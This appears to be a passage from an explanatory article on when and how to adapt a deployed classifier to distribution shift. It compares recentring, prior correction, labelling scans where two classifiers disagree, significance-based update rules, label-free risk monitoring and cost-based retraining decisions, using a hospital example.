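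Jhawar and Wang worked out exactly when recentring helps in a simple case. Two equally common classes have normally distributed scores with means −μ and +μ, each with standard deviation σ, and the cut-off is 0. In the target environment, every score shifts by δ. The user can keep the cut-off at 0 or move it to the average of n target scores.

If the user leaves it alone, the error grows with δ. If the user recentres, the error does not depend on δ at all, because the new cut-off follows the scores. It depends only on how far the sample average happens to fall from the true one. Jhawar and Wang prove that for every n there is one critical shift, below which it is better to do nothing and above which it is better to recentre:

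critical δ ≈ √(μ² + σ²) / √n.

With μ = 2 and σ = 1, the critical shift is about 0.32 for 50 inputs and 0.71 for ten. The original error is 2.3%. If nothing has changed, recentring raises it to 2.8% with 50 inputs and 5.1% with ten. Most of this added error comes from chance variation in the class mix, which accounts for four fifths of the variance of the average score. For example, if 28 of the 50 inputs happen to belong to the upper class, the average rises even though no score has moved.

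The square root of μ² + σ² is the standard deviation of all the scores together, so the critical shift is one standard error of the sample mean. A two-sided test at the 5% level gives a significant result only if the average moves by at least 1.96 standard errors, so it would detect a shift of the critical size 17% of the time. If the shift is twice that size, recentring lowers the error from 4.5% to 2.8%, but the test still misses the shift about half the time. Someone who recentres only after a significant result will often skip a correction that would reduce the error on average.

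The 5% level makes false alarms rare, which is sensible if a false alarm is expensive. Here a needless correction costs half a percentage point. But this argument for correcting early works only if the user knows that the scores have moved together. Under label shift, the best cut-off for the same model is

t = σ² / (2μ) × log[(1 − π) / π],

where π is now the share of the upper class. If π rises from 50% to 60%, the best cut-off moves down to −0.10, while recentring moves it up to 0.40. At hospital B, the best cut-off is 0.75 standard deviations lower than the old one, and recentring puts it 0.87 higher. More data would not help, since a precise average only makes B more certain to move the cut-off to the wrong place.

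The first two rows of the earlier table illustrate a general result. For any average strictly between 0 and μ, Jhawar and Wang construct two targets with that average, one where the scores have moved and recentring is better, and another where only the class mix has changed and leaving the cut-off alone is better. The targets' full distributions differ, so a richer summary than the average could distinguish them with enough data.

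### When no unlabelled evidence is enough

In Jhawar and Wang's other example, described at the start, even the full distributions are identical. Three types of input make up 45%, 25% and 30% of the target. The original classifier flags only the first type, and the adapted one flags only the second.

| | First type | Second type | Third type | Error of original | Error of adapted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
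| Chance of disease in one target | 25% | 67.5% | 18.75% | 56% | 25% |
| Chance of disease in the other | 75% | 31.5% | 6.25% | 21% | 53% |

If the two targets are equally likely, any rule based on unlabelled inputs picks the worse classifier at least half the time. On average, this adds at least 16 percentage points to the error rate. The limit applies even to a rule trained on thousands of earlier deployments.

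They also prove that an action is safe to choose if it is the best one in every target that fits the evidence. This condition is easier to meet than the one for knowing the error rate, which Garg and colleagues showed can't be known without assumptions. Suppose B knows that its shift is a label shift but doesn't know its prevalence. A cut-off suited to 60% prevalence beats A's cut-off whenever the true prevalence is above about 40%. If the evidence shows which side of that threshold the prevalence is on, B can choose between the two cut-offs without knowing either one's error.

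The order in which inputs arrive can also matter, because many methods update the model batch by batch. Jhawar and Wang tested five options, including leaving the model unchanged, on the corrupted photographs of CIFAR-100-C. They built pairs of targets with the same images, one in random order and the other in a correlated order. The best option differed within 157 of 270 pairs. On DomainNet-126, which contains photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches, it differed within 33 of 36 pairs, and leaving the model unchanged was always best when the order was correlated.

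A rule that uses only overall statistics, such as average confidence, cannot distinguish two deployments that contain the same images in different orders. On CIFAR-100-C, the best such rule chose options whose error was on average 1.2 points above that of the best option. A rule that also used changes from one stretch of images to the next reduced this gap to 0.3 points. This advantage came from deployments that Jhawar and Wang had built to make order matter. When they generated the deployments at random instead, the order-aware rule did slightly worse than an earlier rule that ignored order (0.34 points against 0.21).

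The best option also depended on batch size. In a subset of the CIFAR-100-C targets, the best option with batches of 200 differed from the best with batches of 50 in 31% of cases, and from the best with batches of 20 in half. A vendor's evidence that an adaptation works on large batches is therefore weak evidence that it will work for a hospital with 50 scans.

### Using labels to choose between models

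A few labels can settle some choices that unlabelled inputs cannot. *When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* describes PORTAL, a method for choosing among candidate models by collecting labels. All candidates make their predictions before any labels are collected. PORTAL groups the inputs by these predictions, since a label can help choose between two candidates only where they disagree. It stops collecting labels when the remaining ones could not change the choice, or when the possible gain in accuracy is too small to justify another label.

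The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with always keeping the current model. The selection rules differ somewhat between the data sets.

| Images | Always use the alternative | Use it only when labels favour it |
|---|---|---|
| PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons, sketches) | −5.8 | +2.3 |
| VLCS (photographs from four collections) | −11.3 | −0.4 |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted photographs) | +1.4 | +0.6 |

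On PACS, using three labels per batch to decide when to switch made a harmful alternative useful. The gain was 2.3 points, or 1.8 without counting the labelled images themselves. When PORTAL chose the three images at random instead of looking for strong disagreement, the gain was half as large. Using labels to decide when to switch doesn't always help. It did slightly worse than never switching on VLCS, and worse than always switching on ImageNet-C.

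The paper also warns that an unrepresentative set of labelled images can make the worse classifier look better, in which case collecting more of them makes the wrong choice more certain. A hospital can limit labelling to scans on which two classifiers disagree, but it should label all of those scans or a random sample of them.

This approach suits hospital B. The original classifier and the one with prior correction disagree on 17% of B's scans, which is eight or nine of the 50. The corrected classifier is right on 69% of these scans if the shift is a label shift, but on only 29% if it is the covariate shift in the earlier table. If radiologists label nine such scans and B adopts whichever classifier is right more often, B picks the better classifier 89% of the time under label shift and 92% under covariate shift, even though the unlabelled scores are identical in the two cases.

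Choosing between two classifiers is also easier than measuring the error of one. To show at the 5% level that the corrected classifier is better, with 80% power, B needs about 45 labels from scans on which the two disagree. To show that the original classifier's error is above 15%, it needs about 340 labels from randomly chosen scans. B needs a pool of about 260 scans to find the 45 disagreements, but most of the pool can stay unlabelled.

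### Asking for proof of improvement

*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this check for language models that choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a customer's message. When labelled data arrive from a new environment, the method trains an updated model and compares it with the current one on 80 labelled items held out of training. It accepts the update only if the updated model wins significantly more items than it loses, by a one-sided test at the 10% level, and its accuracy on earlier environments drops by no more than 5 points.

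With a small model, this rule made the right decision every time. It accepted updates for three new environments, where accuracy on the held-out items rose by 11 to 33 points, and rejected updates on data that had not changed. An earlier version of the rule tested whether the current model had become worse. Such a test can miss a valuable update as well as prompt a damaging one. In one of the three environments, the earlier version never updated the model because its accuracy had not fallen significantly, although an update could raise it by 17 to 26 points. Replacing the new rule with the earlier one lowered final accuracy by 4.6 points on average.

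With a larger model, which left less room for improvement, the rule became too strict. In one environment, the update gained 2.5 to 7.5 points on the 80 items, but the gain was never statistically significant, so Saeed and colleagues rejected the update in all three runs. Their final accuracy was 0.4 to 1.4 points below that of methods that always updated. The problem would be much worse with nine labels. If B required significance at the 5% level, the corrected classifier would have to be right on at least eight of the nine scans, which happens only 18% of the time under label shift.

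Predicting whether an update will help before collecting the labels for it is even harder. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, studied 546 cameras that photograph wild animals. At the end of each period, the user can label the new images and retrain, or skip the update. The right decision depends on whether the retrained model would do better than the current one in the next period, which the user hasn't seen yet.

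In a set of periods where half favoured adapting and half favoured skipping adaptation, rules based on the model's confidence or on its image features did about as well as random guessing. Always making the right decision would have raised accuracy by 11.3 points.

True labels do not guarantee a useful update either. On 20 of the cameras, the original model averaged 75.8% accuracy. Ordinary retraining on all the labelled images so far reduced this to 53.2%, because a few species dominated the images and the mix of animals kept changing. A training method designed for rare classes, which also changed fewer of the model's parameters, raised accuracy to 82.2%. An update can therefore fail because of the training method, even when the model does need adapting.

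### Watching a model that keeps adapting

Some systems adapt to every batch, so a decision that was good at the start may not stay good. For these systems, *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* applies Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm rule to the average risk of all the model versions used so far. The limit is still the original model's source risk plus the tolerance. If true labels are available, each loss is that of the version in use at the time.

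Without labels, the monitor counts inputs on which the current model is uncertain. Adaptation can make this count misleading, because entropy minimisation raises confidence whether or not the answers are right. After every update, the monitor therefore runs the new version on 1,000 labelled source inputs and chooses the uncertainty threshold that best separates right answers from wrong ones. Its limit on false alarms also assumes that any increase in uncertain but correct answers from the source to the target is offset by confident mistakes.

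In the experiments in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, the risk eventually exceeded the limit as noise grew, even with adaptation, though later than without it. Under severe noise, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for each adaptation method. On satellite images from later years, the risk rose but stayed within the limit, and the monitor raised no alarm. In another test, a model was deliberately made to collapse by updating it in very large steps until it gave every image the same label. The monitor detected this soon afterwards, even though it relied on the collapsed model's own confidence.

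These experiments allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. Confirming the assumption about the target requires labels. The count of uncertain answers also worked badly for methods that change only a network's last layer, for which the distance between an input's features and the nearest class was more informative. A hospital that uses a self-adapting classifier should keep labelling a random sample of scans, because the label-free monitor can fail in ways that only labels would show.

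### Comparing the costs

Whether to adapt depends on what each mistake would cost. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, summarise this in one ratio:

α = cost of retraining / (cost of one mistake × number of predictions per period).

Regol and colleagues worked out in hindsight which retraining schedule would have been cheapest on data about electricity prices. It was best never to retrain when α = 0.9, and to retrain 5.6 times on average when α = 0.1. ADWIN, a widely used shift detector, triggered one retraining on average in both cases because it ignores cost. Regol and colleagues did better by forecasting the accuracy of future models, but their forecasts need a record of earlier models and data sets, which B does not have.

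B can still compare its options directly. Suppose it will read 1,000 scans before it next reviews the classifier, and counts a missed disease and a false flag as equally bad. Its scanners are the same make as A's, so only label shift and covariate shift remain as explanations. Many of its patients come by referral, so its staff put the chance of label shift at 70%. This figure is a judgement that the unlabelled scores cannot improve. The table shows how many more errors each policy makes, on average, than the better of the two classifiers would.

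| Policy | Under label shift | Under covariate shift | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the classifier alone | 65 | 0 | 46 |
| Apply the prior correction at once | 0 | 74 | 22 |
| Label nine disagreements and follow the majority | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Label nine disagreements and correct only if significant at 5% | 54 | 0 | 38 |

Without labels, B should apply the correction if it thinks label shift is more than 53% likely. Nine labels reduce the expected number of extra errors from 22 to 7, which is worth a few minutes of a radiologist's time. But if B then applies the correction only when the result is statistically significant, it does worse than if it had applied the correction without any labels. A significance test limits the chance of a needless update but doesn't account for the harm of missing a needed one, and here the two mistakes are about equally harmful.

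The decision also depends on how much work adaptation creates. If B has to revalidate the classifier after any change, and counts that work as equal to 30 errors, then without labels it should adapt only if it thinks label shift is at least 75% likely. B thinks label shift is less likely than that, so it would leave the classifier unchanged.

The relative harm of the two kinds of mistake can matter even more. Under covariate shift, the prior correction prevents about 5 missed diseases per 100 scans and adds about 12 false flags. If a missed disease is more than 2.5 times as bad as a false flag, the correction is the better choice under both explanations, and B doesn't need labels to decide. With that weighting, a lower cut-off would have been better at A too, so part of the benefit comes from fixing the original cut-off. The conclusion also depends on having ruled out a new scanner, because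 if one had raised every score, the correction would add about 13 false flags for each missed disease it prevented.

More labels are worth collecting only while they could change the decision. After the first nine labels, B expects the risk of choosing the wrong classifier to add about 7 errors per 1,000 scans. Knowing for certain which classifier is better could prevent no more errors than that, so B should stop labelling once the next batch of labels would cost more than avoiding those errors is worth.
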